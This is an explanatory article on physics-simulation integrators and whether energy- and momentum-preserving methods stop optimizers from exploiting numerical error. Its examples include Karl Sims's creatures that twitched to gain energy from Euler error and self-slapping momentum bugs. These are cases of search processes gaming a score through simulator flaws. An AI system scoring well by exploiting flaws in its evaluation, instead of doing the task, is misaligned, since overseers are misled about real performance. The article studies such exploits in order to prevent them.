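# Do structure-preserving integrators stop optimizers from exploiting simulation error?

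## How simulators step through time, and what structure-preserving integrators guarantee

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move. It stores the position and velocity of every object at one instant, works out the forces, and uses them to compute the positions and velocities an instant later. Engineers use simulators to test robots and spacecraft before building them. Researchers also use them to train control programs, because a simulated robot can fall over a million times without damage. The integrator is the rule for computing the new positions and velocities, and the time step, h, is the interval between one instant and the next.

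Training in simulation needs an optimizer, which here means any search process that scores simulated behaviour and keeps what scores best, such as evolution, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) or a trajectory planner. Every practical integrator makes small errors. Because the score depends only on the simulated motion, the search keeps behaviour that scores higher through these errors just as it would keep a better gait. An exploit is behaviour that scores well only because the simulation differs from the physics it represents. In the classic kind, the simulated system gains energy that has no physical source.

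Structure-preserving integrators keep energy, momentum or a related quantity constant, or nearly constant, by construction. They have proved useful in astronomy and molecular dynamics, where simulations run for so many steps that even a tiny steady drift in energy would ruin the result. When training a controller, an integrator that prevents energy drift would also keep the optimizer from exploiting it. But integrators differ in what they preserve, and a training run can easily violate the conditions they depend on.

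Robot simulators have been slow to adopt structure-preserving integrators. In *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates*, Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues (2023) criticize four widely used packages (MuJoCo, Brax, Drake and Bullet) for using integrators with unrealistic energy behaviour. They also object that these packages let joints stretch or bodies overlap a little to keep the computation stable, which widens the gap between simulated and real robots.

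### Energy, momentum and the Hamiltonian

Kinetic energy is the energy of motion, half the mass times the speed squared. Potential energy is energy stored by position, as in a raised weight or a stretched spring. Momentum is mass times velocity, and angular momentum is its counterpart for rotation.

The Hamiltonian, H, expresses the total energy in terms of positions q and momenta p. For the systems considered here, it is kinetic plus potential energy. H also determines the motion, since each position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q. Without friction, motors or other outside influences, H stays constant along the true motion, but whether it does so along the computed motion depends on the integrator.

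### One spring, four integrators

A mass of 1 on a frictionless spring has displacement q, velocity v (equal to its momentum, since the mass is 1) and angular frequency w. The force on it is −w²q, its energy is E = ½v² + ½w²q², and one oscillation lasts 2π/w. With the time step h chosen so that wh = 0.1, each oscillation takes about 63 steps. In the rules below, a prime marks the value one step later.

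The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, extrapolates along the current velocity and the current force:

q′ = q + h v
v′ = v − h w² q

Both quantities change during the step, but the rule treats them as constant. Suppose the mass starts at rest at q = 1. After one step, explicit Euler leaves it at 1, because its initial velocity was zero, and gives it a velocity of −0.1w. A real mass would have moved to 0.995 by then. The simulated mass has gained speed while the spring is still stretched as far as before, so its energy has risen by 1 percent.

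The same thing happens from every starting state. Square the two lines, add them with the right weights, and the cross terms cancel to leave

E′ = (1 + (wh)²) E.

An energy gain of one percent per step compounds to 87 percent per oscillation, and after ten oscillations the mass has about 520 times its original energy. A step ten times shorter cuts the growth to about 6.5 percent per oscillation but does not stop it. The growth rate per unit of time is roughly w²h, so a spring with twice the frequency gains energy four times as fast. An optimizer that rewards speed can therefore favour stiff parts that vibrate quickly. The swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s drew energy from an Euler integrator. More elaborate rules of the ordinary type have the same problem in a milder form. *A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2016) notes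 that even advanced ones eventually produce physically implausible motion in a system as simple as a chain of pendulums.

Symplectic Euler differs from explicit Euler in one symbol. It updates the velocity first and then moves the mass with the new velocity:

v′ = v − h w² q
q′ = q + h v′

The energy E still changes at each step, by exactly ½hw²(q′v′ − qv). The quantity ½hw²qv changes by the same amount, so E − ½hw²qv is exactly constant. The correction term ½hw²qv never exceeds wh/2, or 5 percent, of E in magnitude. If the mass starts at rest, its simulated energy therefore stays between 4.8 percent below and 5.3 percent above its starting value, apart from rounding error, however long the simulation runs.

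The Störmer–Verlet method splits the velocity update into two halves:

u = v − ½h w² q
q′ = q + h u
v′ = u − ½h w² q′

This scheme exactly conserves ½v² + ½w²q²(1 − (wh)²/4), which at wh = 0.1 is within 0.25 percent of the energy. The extra accuracy takes almost no extra computation, because each step reuses the force from the end of the previous one. *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2003) traces the scheme back to Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Molecular dynamics programs use it more than any other integrator.

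The implicit midpoint rule uses the average of the old and new states:

q′ = q + ½h (v + v′)
v′ = v − ½h w² (q + q′)

The unknowns now appear on both sides, so the program has to solve an equation at every step. Multiplying the second line by ½(v + v′) shows that the spring loses as much energy as the mass gains in kinetic energy, so their total energy stays exactly the same.

A spring is an unusually easy system. *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the first chapter of a textbook by Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, compares the same four methods on a planet orbiting a fixed sun. The planet spiralled outwards under explicit Euler with a step of 0.0005. The other three methods kept it near its ellipse with a step a hundred times longer, though the ellipse slowly turned. The last three columns below give the chapter's results for how orbit errors scale with the elapsed time t and the step h.

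| Integrator | Spring energy at wh = 0.1 | Orbit: energy error | Orbit: angular momentum error | Orbit: error in computed state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit Euler | grows 87% per oscillation | t·h | t·h | t²·h |
| Symplectic Euler | within about 5% | h | 0 | t·h |
| Störmer–Verlet | within 0.25% | h² | 0 | t·h² |
| Implicit midpoint | exact | h² | 0 | t·h² |

The midpoint rule no longer conserves energy exactly on the orbit, because gravity, unlike a spring force, is not proportional to distance. The values in the last column grow with time for every method, so a planet can have almost the right energy and still be in the wrong place.

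### What "symplectic" and "variational" mean

The state of the spring is a point in a plane with position on one axis and momentum on the other, so a patch of nearby starting states covers some area. The true motion moves the patch and may change its shape, but keeps its area the same. Explicit Euler enlarges the area by 1 percent per step at wh = 0.1, while the other three methods preserve it. An integrator is symplectic if it preserves this area for every Hamiltonian system. With several moving parts, the sum of the signed areas of the patch's projections onto the separate position–momentum planes must stay constant. Hairer and colleagues write the condition as AᵀJA = J, where A is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and J is the matrix with blocks 0, I, −I, 0.

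That definition does not involve energy. The robotics literature sometimes treats symplecticity and energy conservation as the same thing, and Lee and colleagues describe "symplectic" as meaning energy-conserving. The two are related, but establishing the link requires a theorem that holds only under certain conditions.

In classical mechanics, the true path between two fixed endpoints makes the action stationary, where the action is kinetic minus potential energy added up over time. Integrators usually approximate the equations of motion derived from this principle. Variational integrators instead approximate the action first and derive the update rule from that approximation. Marsden and West (2001) review this approach in *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators*.

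For a unit mass with potential energy U, one can approximate the action over one step by

h [ ½((q₁ − q₀)/h)² − U(q₀) ].

Add these terms along a chain of positions and require that a small shift in any intermediate position q_k leaves the sum unchanged to first order. The result is

(q_{k+1} − 2q_k + q_{k−1}) / h² = −U′(q_k),

where U′ is the slope of U. This is Störmer–Verlet again, written without velocities. Every integrator that comes from such a construction is symplectic. West (2004), in *Variational Integrators*, adds the converse, that all symplectic integrators for systems of this kind are variational.

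### Energy error that stays bounded

Why should preserving area keep the energy in check? The usual explanation runs through backward error analysis. Instead of measuring how far the computed points lie from the true path, one looks for a slightly different system whose own true path runs through the computed points. For a symplectic integrator this neighbouring system is again Hamiltonian, so it has a conserved energy of its own, the modified energy. For Störmer–Verlet it has the form

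H̃ = H + h²H₃ + h⁴H₅ + …

Each constant quantity found above for the spring is its integrator's modified energy H̃, up to a constant factor very close to 1 at wh = 0.1. The simulated state stays on a curve of constant H̃, which lies slightly inside the curve of constant H in some places and slightly outside it in others, so the energy H wobbles but does not drift.

For most systems the series does not converge, so one has to cut it off after some number N of terms. What remains makes H̃ change by an amount of order h^(N+1) per step, or h^N times t over a run of length t. This gives the theorem that Hairer and colleagues prove for Störmer–Verlet:

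|H(t) − H(0)| ≤ C h² + C_N h^N t, for t up to h^(−N).

If the Hamiltonian is analytic (given everywhere by convergent power series), choosing the best cut-off for each h shrinks the second term to C₀e^(−c/h) t, and the bound holds for times up to e^(c/h). The constant c is inversely proportional to the highest frequency in the system. The time limit is finite, but for a small enough step it is far longer than any practical run.

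The conditions matter more than the constants with an optimizer. The forces have to be smooth, since C_N depends on bounds for the derivatives of H up to order N + 1. A hard contact, where a force appears when two bodies touch, has no such bounds. The motion also has to stay inside a bounded region where the constants apply, a requirement Chyba, Hairer and Vilmart state explicitly in *The role of symplectic integrators in optimal control*.

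The step size has to stay fixed. For the spring, symplectic Euler conserves E − ½hw²qv, which depends on h. If h changes, the next update conserves a different quantity, and the errors no longer cancel. For example, if wh is 0.1 whenever qv is rising and 0.05 whenever it is falling, the mass's energy grows by about 10 percent per oscillation, even though every step is symplectic.

The step size h also has to be small compared with the period of the fastest vibration in the system. On the spring, Störmer–Verlet is stable only for wh below 2. At wh = 2.1 it still preserves area exactly, but it stretches the patch in one direction and squeezes it in another, and the energy soon grows about 3.5-fold with every step. The theorem stops being useful well below wh = 2. Hairer and colleagues point out that molecular dynamics programs routinely run at wh of about ½, where the "exponentially small"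 term is no longer small and any good energy behaviour needs a separate explanation. An optimizer that can choose the stiffness of a body can change w, and so can push a simulation out of the safe range without changing h.

Finally, the Hamiltonian must not change with time. A controller that changes a spring's stiffness during the motion breaks this condition, as does a motor that follows a schedule. Variational integrators can include outside forces by adding the forces' work to the discrete action principle. West shows a lightly damped system in which a second-order variational method tracks the energy loss better than an ordinary fourth-order method. He recommends the approach for mostly conservative systems with weak extra forces, such as a satellite under slight drag, and expects little benefit where outside forces dominate. A walking robot seems much closer to the second case, because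 its motors are strong and a foot strikes the ground at every stride.

The benefit of a structure-preserving integrator depends partly on the length of the run. Chyba and colleagues tested symplectic methods on optimal control problems, where the conditions for an optimal trajectory form a Hamiltonian system. In a small geometric problem whose solution passes close to an unstable equilibrium, they computed the time after which a path stops being optimal. The exact value was 8.42. With a step size of h = 0.1, Störmer–Verlet gave 8.50 and an ordinary method of the same order gave 4.50. They found that symplectic methods had no real advantage for transferring a spacecraft between orbits or steering a submerged body, because the time intervals were too short for drift to matter. Many training episodes are also short, and over a few seconds an accurate ordinary integrator may leave an optimizer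 no more error to exploit than a structure-preserving one would.

### Momentum that stays exact

By Noether's theorem, momentum conservation comes from symmetry. If shifting a whole system in any direction doesn't change its physics, its total linear momentum is constant, and if rotating it doesn't, its angular momentum is constant. The theorem also has a discrete version. When the approximate action of a variational integrator has either symmetry, the corresponding momentum stays exactly constant, apart from rounding error.

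Newton's argument for planets shows the mechanism. Between kicks of gravity, the planet moves in a straight line, and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Each kick points at the sun, so it shifts the planet's next position parallel to the line joining the sun and the planet at the moment of the kick. That line is the base of the next triangle swept out, so the kick doesn't change the triangle's base, height or area. Angular momentum is proportional to the area swept per unit of time, so it is conserved whatever the step size.

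This guarantee is therefore more robust than the energy bound, because it holds for any step size and any length of run, as long as the system keeps the symmetry. A force from a floor or a fixed anchor breaks the symmetry, and the body's momentum then correctly changes. Most integrators preserve linear momentum when the forces between bodies cancel in pairs, so the choice of integrator matters mainly for angular momentum, as the orbit comparison shows.

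### An energy balance that closes at every step

Energy-conserving integrators, such as discrete-gradient methods, deal with energy directly. Instead of the force at a point, they use an average force F over the step, chosen so that its work equals the drop in potential energy:

F · (q′ − q) = U(q) − U(q′).

For the spring, F is −½w²(q + q′), and the discrete-gradient method is the same as the implicit midpoint rule. For other forces the two methods differ, and only the discrete-gradient method conserves energy exactly.

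Now add a motor force f:

q′ = q + ½h (v + v′)
v′ = v + h (F + f)

Multiplying the second line by ½(v + v′) gives E′ − E = f · (q′ − q), so the energy changes by exactly the work the motor does. The energy balance error, meaning the change in energy minus the work done on the system, is therefore zero. This holds even if the motor is strong or the step is long or varies, provided that the equations have a solution and the program finds it.

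The last proviso matters because solvers stop at a tolerance. A leftover error ε in the velocity equation adds about εv to the energy of a unit mass moving at speed v in that step. For a mass of 1 kilogram moving at 1 metre per second, with 1,000 steps per second and a tolerance of one millionth of a metre per second, this adds at most about a thousandth of a joule per second, which is tiny. With a tolerance a thousand times looser, it adds up to a joule per second, which a search could well exploit if it can make the errors point the same way.

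Solving equations at every step also takes time, and most variational integrators for jointed bodies have to do it. With the standard method, the work grows as the cube of the number of joint motions. Lee and colleagues reduced this to linear growth, and their faster equation solver alone gave a 53-fold speed-up for a body with 100 joint motions.

### Why no integrator has everything

An integrator with a fixed time step cannot, in general, be symplectic, preserve momentum and conserve energy exactly all at once. West credits this result to Ge and Marsden's *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988).

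The modified energy H̃ gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a symplectic method also kept the true energy H exactly constant. Then both H and H̃ would be constant along the computed motion. If the system has no other conserved quantities, this is possible only if H̃ is a function of H, and then the computed motion follows the true paths exactly, with errors only in timing. The spring is simple enough for this to happen. The implicit midpoint rule is symplectic and conserves the spring's energy exactly, but runs about 0.08 percent slow at wh = 0.1. There is little reason to expect the same for a double pendulum or a robot arm.

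As West describes it, researchers have therefore split between two kinds of momentum-preserving method, symplectic and energy-conserving. The choice is partly a matter of taste when simulating planets, but when an optimizer uses the simulator, it determines which errors remain for the optimizer to find. Under symplectic Euler, the energy of the spring oscillates within a band, so a mass that comes off the spring at the top of the band flies away with about 5 percent more energy than it started with. An energy-conserving method removes that error but gives up the area-preserving structure and the long-run theorems that rest on it. Conserving energy exactly also does little to ensure accurate positions, since many wrong motions have the right energy.

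## Swimming creatures that drew energy from Euler integration

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, then at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved simulated creatures made of rectangular blocks. Each creature's genes set the size of its blocks, the joints between them and a small neural network that drove the joints, so evolution could change both body and behaviour. To simulate water, Sims switched gravity off and added a viscous force that resisted the movement of every exposed surface. Each creature swam for perhaps ten simulated seconds, and its score was the average speed of its centre of mass. The best fifth of about 300 creatures survived and bred, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

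Some of the early swimmers moved impossibly fast. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes with Sims among its authors, explains why. The simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion. But errors built up when parts moved quickly, so evolution favoured creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts. The twitching gave them "free energy" that drove them through the water. Sims also had trouble with jumping creatures, but the collision code caused that problem. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video of the results, includes some outtakes of unexpected cheating.

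When Sims published the work in 1994, he warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even round-off errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics simulator, though not the most practical one. He also suggested that future work might score distance travelled per unit of energy consumed. With an integrator that adds energy, that score would have rewarded the exploit even more, because energy created by integration error doesn't count as consumed.

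Lehman and colleagues do not describe the patch that ended the twitching, but the system Sims published had replaced Euler's method with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method. This method evaluates the forces several times per step, estimates the error and shortens the step when the estimate is too large. The simulator typically took one to five steps for each thirtieth of a second. As far as the record shows, Sims fixed the problem with a more accurate integrator, not a structure-preserving one.

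Exploits of this general kind still turn up. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as well as evolutionary algorithms routinely finding them, including exploits of bugs in a hand-written physics engine. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot for learning research, reports that policies exploited simulator inaccuracies in early attempts to move behaviour from simulation to hardware.

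### Why small, fast parts pay

A mass on a spring shows why speed mattered. On a plot with axes wq and v, the true motion follows a circle, and the energy is half the square of the radius. An explicit Euler step moves along the tangent, which lies outside the circle in both directions, so every step adds energy, wherever the mass is in its swing.

The energy therefore grows steadily at the rate found earlier, about hw², so doubling the frequency quadruples the rate. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (2017) obtains the same rate by backward error analysis. Explicit Euler nearly follows a neighbouring system, a spring with negative friction.

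If the step is 1/150 of a second, the shortest typical step in Sims's published system, a part that swings once a second gains 30 percent in energy every second. The energy of a part that swings five times a second grows more than 600-fold every second.

Small parts are the easiest to make oscillate quickly. For a rotating limb, w² is the stiffness of the joint divided by the limb's moment of inertia. Halving every dimension of the limb cuts its mass 8-fold and its moment of inertia 32-fold, so with the same joint stiffness the limb gains energy 32 times as fast. In Sims's published rules, a muscle's strength depended on the largest cross-section of the two parts it joined, so a tiny limb on a large body could have a muscle sized for the body.

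This is a reconstruction, since Lehman and colleagues give no equations for the swimmers. But the published creatures had at least two sources of spring-like force. Restoring springs pushed a joint back when it passed the end of its range. A neural network that took a joint's angle as input and pushed the joint in the opposite direction would also have acted as a spring.

### Drag in the water

Drag takes energy out, and might be expected to stop the exploit. Let the drag on a unit mass be −cv, so that the energy of a real oscillation decays at an average rate c. If the program computes both the spring force and the drag from the old state, explicit Euler changes the energy of the oscillation, on average, by the factor

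1 − hc + (wh)²

per step. The part gains energy whenever hw² exceeds c. Viscous drag in Sims's simulator was proportional to surface area, so halving a limb's dimensions roughly doubles the rate at which drag slows it. The same change makes Euler's gain 32 times as fast if the joint keeps its stiffness. Shrinking the limb far enough, or stiffening the joint, always tips the balance.

When drag is proportional to the square of the speed, losses grow with the cube of the speed and Euler's gain only with the square. The vibration therefore settles at a constant strength, and the limb keeps beating with energy that the integrator adds. This outcome is less dramatic and perhaps harder to notice.

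Even where drag removes energy faster than Euler's error adds it, the error weakens the damping. Brüdigam and colleagues simulated a damped pendulum with a 1-metre, 1-kilogram link, a joint damping of ½ in SI units and a step of 0.1 seconds. Euler's method drastically underdamped it, while their first-order variational integrator followed the energy loss well after a small initial error. The formula above explains the underdamping. If the link is a uniform rod, then for small swings w² is about 14.7 and c is 1.5 per second. Drag should remove about 14 percent of the energy per step, but Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 − 0.15 + 0.147, or 0.997, so nearly all of the damping disappears. After ten seconds the real pendulum would be practically still, while the simulated one would have about three quarters of its initial energy.

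With the same drag term, symplectic Euler multiplies the energy by 1 − hc on average. This factor is 0.85 here, and the true value is 0.86. The method removes the false gain (wh)² and leaves only a small error in the drag.

### More accuracy or more structure

Both remedies work on Sims's problem, but they leave different errors. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* notes that no explicit Runge–Kutta method is symplectic, so energy could still drift under Sims's replacement. For a frictionless spring with angular frequency w and step size h, Heun's method, a second-order Runge–Kutta method, multiplies the energy by 1 + (wh)⁴/4 at each step. The usual fourth-order Fehlberg formula multiplies it by about 1 + (wh)⁶/187 when wh is small.

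The table compares these with the structure-preserving methods and with backward Euler, which uses the velocity and force at the end of the step instead of at the start.

| Integrator | Spring energy after ten oscillations at wh = 0.1 | Energy growth per step at wh = 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit Euler | about 520 times the original | 5.4-fold |
| Heun | up 1.6% | 5.9-fold |
| Fehlberg, fourth order, fixed step | up 0.0003% | 1.06-fold |
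| Störmer–Verlet | within 0.25%, no drift | 3.5-fold |
| Implicit midpoint | unchanged | none |
| Backward Euler | down 99.8% | falls 5.4-fold |

At wh = 0.1, Fehlberg's formula adds so little energy over ten oscillations that it would hardly affect a search. Higher accuracy was therefore enough to prevent the exploit in slow parts during a short test. But doubling the frequency w makes Heun's energy gain per second 16 times as large and Fehlberg's 64 times. Sims's step-size control had to handle the fast cases, and a fast limb that moves only a tiny distance can easily satisfy an error estimate measured in absolute distance.

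Within their stability limits, the structure-preserving methods do not steadily add energy to the spring at any frequency. Brüdigam and colleagues found the same contrast in a more complex system, a frictionless double pendulum simulated with a step of 0.01 seconds. Heun's method, although of higher order, added energy, while the energy error of their variational integrator stayed bounded.

Popular simulators have since abandoned explicit Euler. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation presents it only for teaching, and calls semi-implicit Euler, which moves bodies with the new velocity, strictly better. Semi-implicit Euler is also the default in DART, another robot simulator, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*. For a mass on a spring, it is the same as symplectic Euler.

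When a program describes a body of linked limbs by its joint angles, the limbs exert forces on one another that depend on their speeds. Semi-implicit Euler is no longer symplectic if it computes these forces from the old velocities. MuJoCo's documentation describes a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under its semi-implicit Euler option but conserves energy well under fourth-order Runge–Kutta. Fast-spinning free bodies of uneven shape can gain energy for a similar reason. A modern simulated swimmer with a whip-like tail might therefore gain some energy from integration error, as Sims's creatures did, even in a simulator that does not use explicit Euler.

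### The line at wh = 2

Symplectic Euler has the same stability limit as Störmer–Verlet, wh = 2. Each step multiplies the state by a two-by-two matrix with determinant 1 and trace 2 − (wh)². Below the limit, the matrix's eigenvalues are complex with magnitude 1, and the state circulates. Above it, one eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1. At wh = 2.1 this eigenvalue is −1.88, so the mass jumps to the opposite side at each step and its amplitude grows 1.88-fold, which multiplies the energy by about 300,000 over ten steps.

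The bounds also become loose before they fail. At wh = 1.9, Störmer–Verlet still conserves its modified energy exactly, but the true energy can rise about tenfold between the middle of a swing and its end. This error is bounded but still large enough for an optimizer to benefit from exploiting it.

Frequency is the square root of stiffness over mass, so a search that designs bodies can double it by making a limb four times lighter or a spring four times stiffer. A search that only trains a controller can also double it by raising the gain, because a controller that pushes a joint back towards a target angle acts like a spring whose stiffness is the gain. DART's documentation lists stiff springs, damping and high-gain controllers as the usual causes of instability with large time steps.

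An oscillation too small to see can make a simulation unstable. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* gives an example with two oscillations of equal energy, one with a frequency of 1 and the other with a frequency of 100 and a hundredth of the displacement. A step of 0.2 would follow the larger oscillation closely enough, but Störmer–Verlet needs a step below 0.02 to keep the smaller one from growing exponentially. *Splitting Methods for differential equations* (2024) shows that no other method built from the same explicit updates allows a longer stable step than repeated Störmer–Verlet for the same number of force evaluations.

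Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 and ran into instability, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They used a commercial physics engine with a step of 0.05 seconds, and spring-like control moved each joint towards a target angle. At that step, a Störmer–Verlet simulation of a spring would become unstable above 6.4 oscillations a second. Their engine handled joints differently but also had a limit. Although they capped the forces, evolution produced creatures that moved too violently for the engine, and the creatures' parts flew off in random directions.

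Taylor and Massey screened for this by counting the engine's warnings and checking for very high velocities, and they aborted the test of any creature that failed. They found weaknesses in other engines too, and concluded that evolution would "almost inevitably" run into them. Screening stops a creature whose simulation has blown up, but it would probably miss one that gains a little energy with each stroke and loses it to the water.

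Drag makes the limit stricter if the program computes it carelessly. With drag based on the old velocity, a drifting mass has a new velocity of (1 − hc)v. If hc is 2.5, the drag reverses the motion and makes it 1.5 times as fast, so the force that should slow a light paddle speeds it up. Symplectic Euler has this fault as well, since drag lies outside the frictionless mechanics that it preserves. On a spring with such drag, its stability condition becomes

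(wh)² + 2hc < 4.

A critically damped joint has just enough damping to return without overshooting. For such a joint, c is 2w and the limit on wh falls from 2 to 0.83, so adding damping to a joint can make its simulation unstable.

Computing drag from the average of the old and new velocities fixes this problem with little extra computation. The new velocity is then v(1 − hc/2)/(1 + hc/2), which is never larger than the old velocity v in size. *A simple and effective Verlet-type algorithm for simulating Langevin dynamics* (2012) presents a Verlet method for damped motion whose stability limit stays at wh = 2. MuJoCo's recommended integrator also solves for the effect of drag and damping on the new velocity.

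### Moving the line with implicit methods

Drag is easy to treat this way because the equation for the new velocity is simple. Stiffness takes more computation. The implicit midpoint rule is stable on a spring for any step size, but the equation it solves at each step involves all the forces. *Implicit-Explicit Variational Integration of Highly Oscillatory Problems* (Stern and Grinspun, 2008) points out that evaluating the forces repeatedly can make the rule as unattractive as Störmer–Verlet with very short steps.

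They also prove an identity that explains the stability. On a spring with a mass of 1, the midpoint rule gives the same positions as Störmer–Verlet with the mass increased to 1 + (wh/2)². The rule adds more mass for stiffer springs, so the motion never becomes fast enough to cross Störmer–Verlet's stability limit. The spring oscillates at 77 percent of its true frequency at wh = 2.1, and at 27 percent at wh = 10. A twitching limb gains no energy under this rule, but it flaps too slowly. *Linear Analysis of Stochastic Verlet-Type Integrators for Langevin Equations* (2025) finds the same tradeoff among damped Verlet methods, which allow a longer stable step only by slowing the simulated motion.

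Stern and Grinspun's method applies the midpoint rule to the fast forces and Störmer–Verlet to the slow ones. If the fast forces are linear springs, each step only requires solving a set of linear equations. The method works well for molecules, whose stiff bonds are known in advance. It is less suited to evolving creatures because the programmer has to specify which forces are fast, and the search can turn a slow joint into a fast one.

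Another way to save work is to use short time steps for fast forces and long ones for slow forces. Some variational integrators do this, and they can fail in a way similar to Sims's exploit. When the impulses from the slow forces resonate with a fast oscillation, its energy grows without limit. Stern and Grinspun cite a result that, for one class of these integrators, every combination of step sizes is arbitrarily close to one with this fault. Their own method avoids the problem by using a single step size.

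MuJoCo added a different option in September 2026. Its "discrete" integrator includes the stiffness of joints, tendons and position controllers in the equation for the new velocity, and stays stable at time steps far beyond 2/w. For a single spring it is the same as backward Euler, which divides the energy by 1 + (wh)² at each step. This eliminates the source of energy that the swimmers drew on, but the simulated spring now loses energy that a real one would keep, almost half of it in each oscillation at wh = 0.1.

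An optimizer can also exploit false damping. A controller with very high gain may make a real arm shake, while in the simulator the integrator damps out the vibration. If the score rewards steady motion, the search will keep that controller.

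## A floating body that cannot push itself along: momentum conservation

Other creatures in Sims's simulator apparently moved without pushing against anything outside themselves, whereas the twitching swimmers pushed against water. In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes creatures that grew paddle-like limbs and travelled by hitting themselves with the paddles. She attributes this to a bug in how the program handled conservation of momentum.

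Hayles gives no source for the story, and the warning from Sims that she quotes beside it is about energy leaks and round-off errors. The nearest first-hand account, by Lehman, Sims and colleagues, is about jumpers. If a creature struck the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. The paddle story may be a loose retelling of this bug or describe a separate one. In both accounts, a body gains momentum by hitting itself.

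When a real paddle hits a creature's body, the body pushes back on the paddle equally hard, so the slap doesn't move the creature as a whole. In a simulation, an optimizer could exploit even a small mismatch between the two pushes. Suppose a 5-kilogram creature slaps itself with an impulse (force multiplied by time) of 2 kg·m/s, and the program applies the full impulse to the body but only 90 percent of the opposite impulse to the paddle. Each slap then adds 0.04 metres per second to the creature's speed. At five slaps a second, and without drag, it would reach 2 metres per second after ten seconds.

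### Why the controller drops out

Take a trunk of mass M at position x and a paddle of mass m at position y, floating in empty space. At step k, a muscle between them exerts a force f_k on the paddle and −f_k on the trunk. Störmer–Verlet, the variational integrator derived earlier, updates their momenta like this:

M (x_{k+1} − x_k)/h = M (x_k − x_{k−1})/h − h f_k
m (y_{k+1} − y_k)/h = m (y_k − y_{k−1})/h + h f_k

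Adding the two lines cancels f_k, so the total momentum after the step equals the total before it. This holds for any force the controller applies, even one that is huge, jerky or timed to exploit the integrator, and it does not require the conditions on the energy bound. If the creature starts at rest, its centre of mass stays where it is, apart from rounding error.

A jointed robot has more equations, but the same cancellation occurs. *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) presents a robot simulator that uses a variational integrator and stores each body's position and orientation separately. For each joint, the simulator solves for one impulse and enters it in the equations of both bodies. If the solver makes a small error in the size of that impulse, the joint separates slightly, but the pushes on the two bodies still cancel.

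Angular momentum requires something more of the forces. Writing × for the vector cross product, each step changes the total angular momentum of the trunk and paddle by

h (y_k − x_k) × f_k.

This is zero if the force acts along the line between the two bodies. A motor in a joint twists one limb one way and its neighbour the other way, so the two torques also cancel. Explicit Euler conserves linear momentum too, since the momentum changes from its two velocity updates add up to zero. But each step adds h² times the cross product of the paddle's velocity relative to the trunk and the force f_k to the angular momentum. A creature could therefore set itself spinning by pulling on a limb that is moving sideways.

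### Turning without angular momentum

A floating body can still turn itself around, and a simulator should allow this. Suppose an astronaut at rest spreads her arms until her upper half has three times the moment of inertia of her lower half. She then twists 40 degrees at the waist, which turns her legs 30 degrees to the right and her chest 10 degrees to the left. Next she pulls in her arms, spreads her legs until the ratio is reversed, and untwists. This turns her chest 30 degrees to the right and her legs 10 degrees to the left. Her whole body now faces 20 degrees to the right of where it started, and her angular momentum was zero throughout. Falling cats right themselves in a similar way.

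A floating body can turn by changing shape, but it cannot travel this way, because changing shape alters its moment of inertia but not its mass. A check for exploits should therefore look at angular momentum, since flagging every floating body that turns would reject valid motion.

### The astronaut test

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov tested momentum conservation in five physics engines (Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX). They simulated a humanoid with 25 degrees of freedom, without a floor or gravity, and measured how far its total momentum drifted. They disclosed that they had developed MuJoCo.

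MuJoCo, their own engine, did badly on linear momentum, mostly because of how it describes a body. The gaming engines store the position and velocity of each limb separately (Cartesian coordinates), so total momentum is a weighted sum of velocities and nothing makes errors build up. MuJoCo stores joint angles. A limb's momentum then depends on sines and cosines of those angles, so the states with a given momentum form a curved surface, and a straight step leaves that surface. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta reduced MuJoCo's drift but could not match the Cartesian engines. The rule that almost any integrator preserves linear momentum when forces cancel in pairs therefore assumes that the program tracks each body separately.

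The drift is easy to exploit in principle. Give an 8-kilogram trunk two mirrored arms, each a massless half-metre rod with a 1-kilogram hand at the end. The arms sweep from straight ahead to straight behind and forward again. During a sweep at angular speed ω, the trunk accelerates at

2mlω² cos θ / (M + 2m),

where m is the mass of a hand, l the length of an arm, M the mass of the trunk and θ the angle between each arm and straight ahead. The acceleration is forward while the hands are in front and backward while they are behind, and over a whole sweep the two should cancel.

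Semi-implicit Euler in joint coordinates does not quite conserve momentum. When the arms reverse, it still computes the acceleration from their old speed. Each sweep therefore includes its last position but not its first, which leaves the trunk with a false velocity of 2mlω²h/(M + 2m) towards the end where the sweep finished. If the arms go back at 5 radians per second and forward at 10, the errors from the two sweeps differ in size, and the trunk gains about 0.075 metres per second per cycle at a step of 0.01 seconds. After ten seconds in a vacuum, the swimmer is moving at about 0.8 metres per second. Shortening the step to 0.001 seconds makes the gain ten times smaller, and applying Störmer–Verlet to each body separately reduces it to zero.

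Results for angular momentum were more mixed. ODE conserved it very well with only an Euler method. Erez and colleagues attribute this to ODE's semi-implicit treatment of Coriolis forces, the speed-dependent forces that arise in rotating bodies. PhysX and Havok left these forces out at the time. A free body of uneven shape should wobble as it tumbles, but without these forces it keeps turning at a fixed rate about a fixed axis, so its angular momentum changes with no outside torque.

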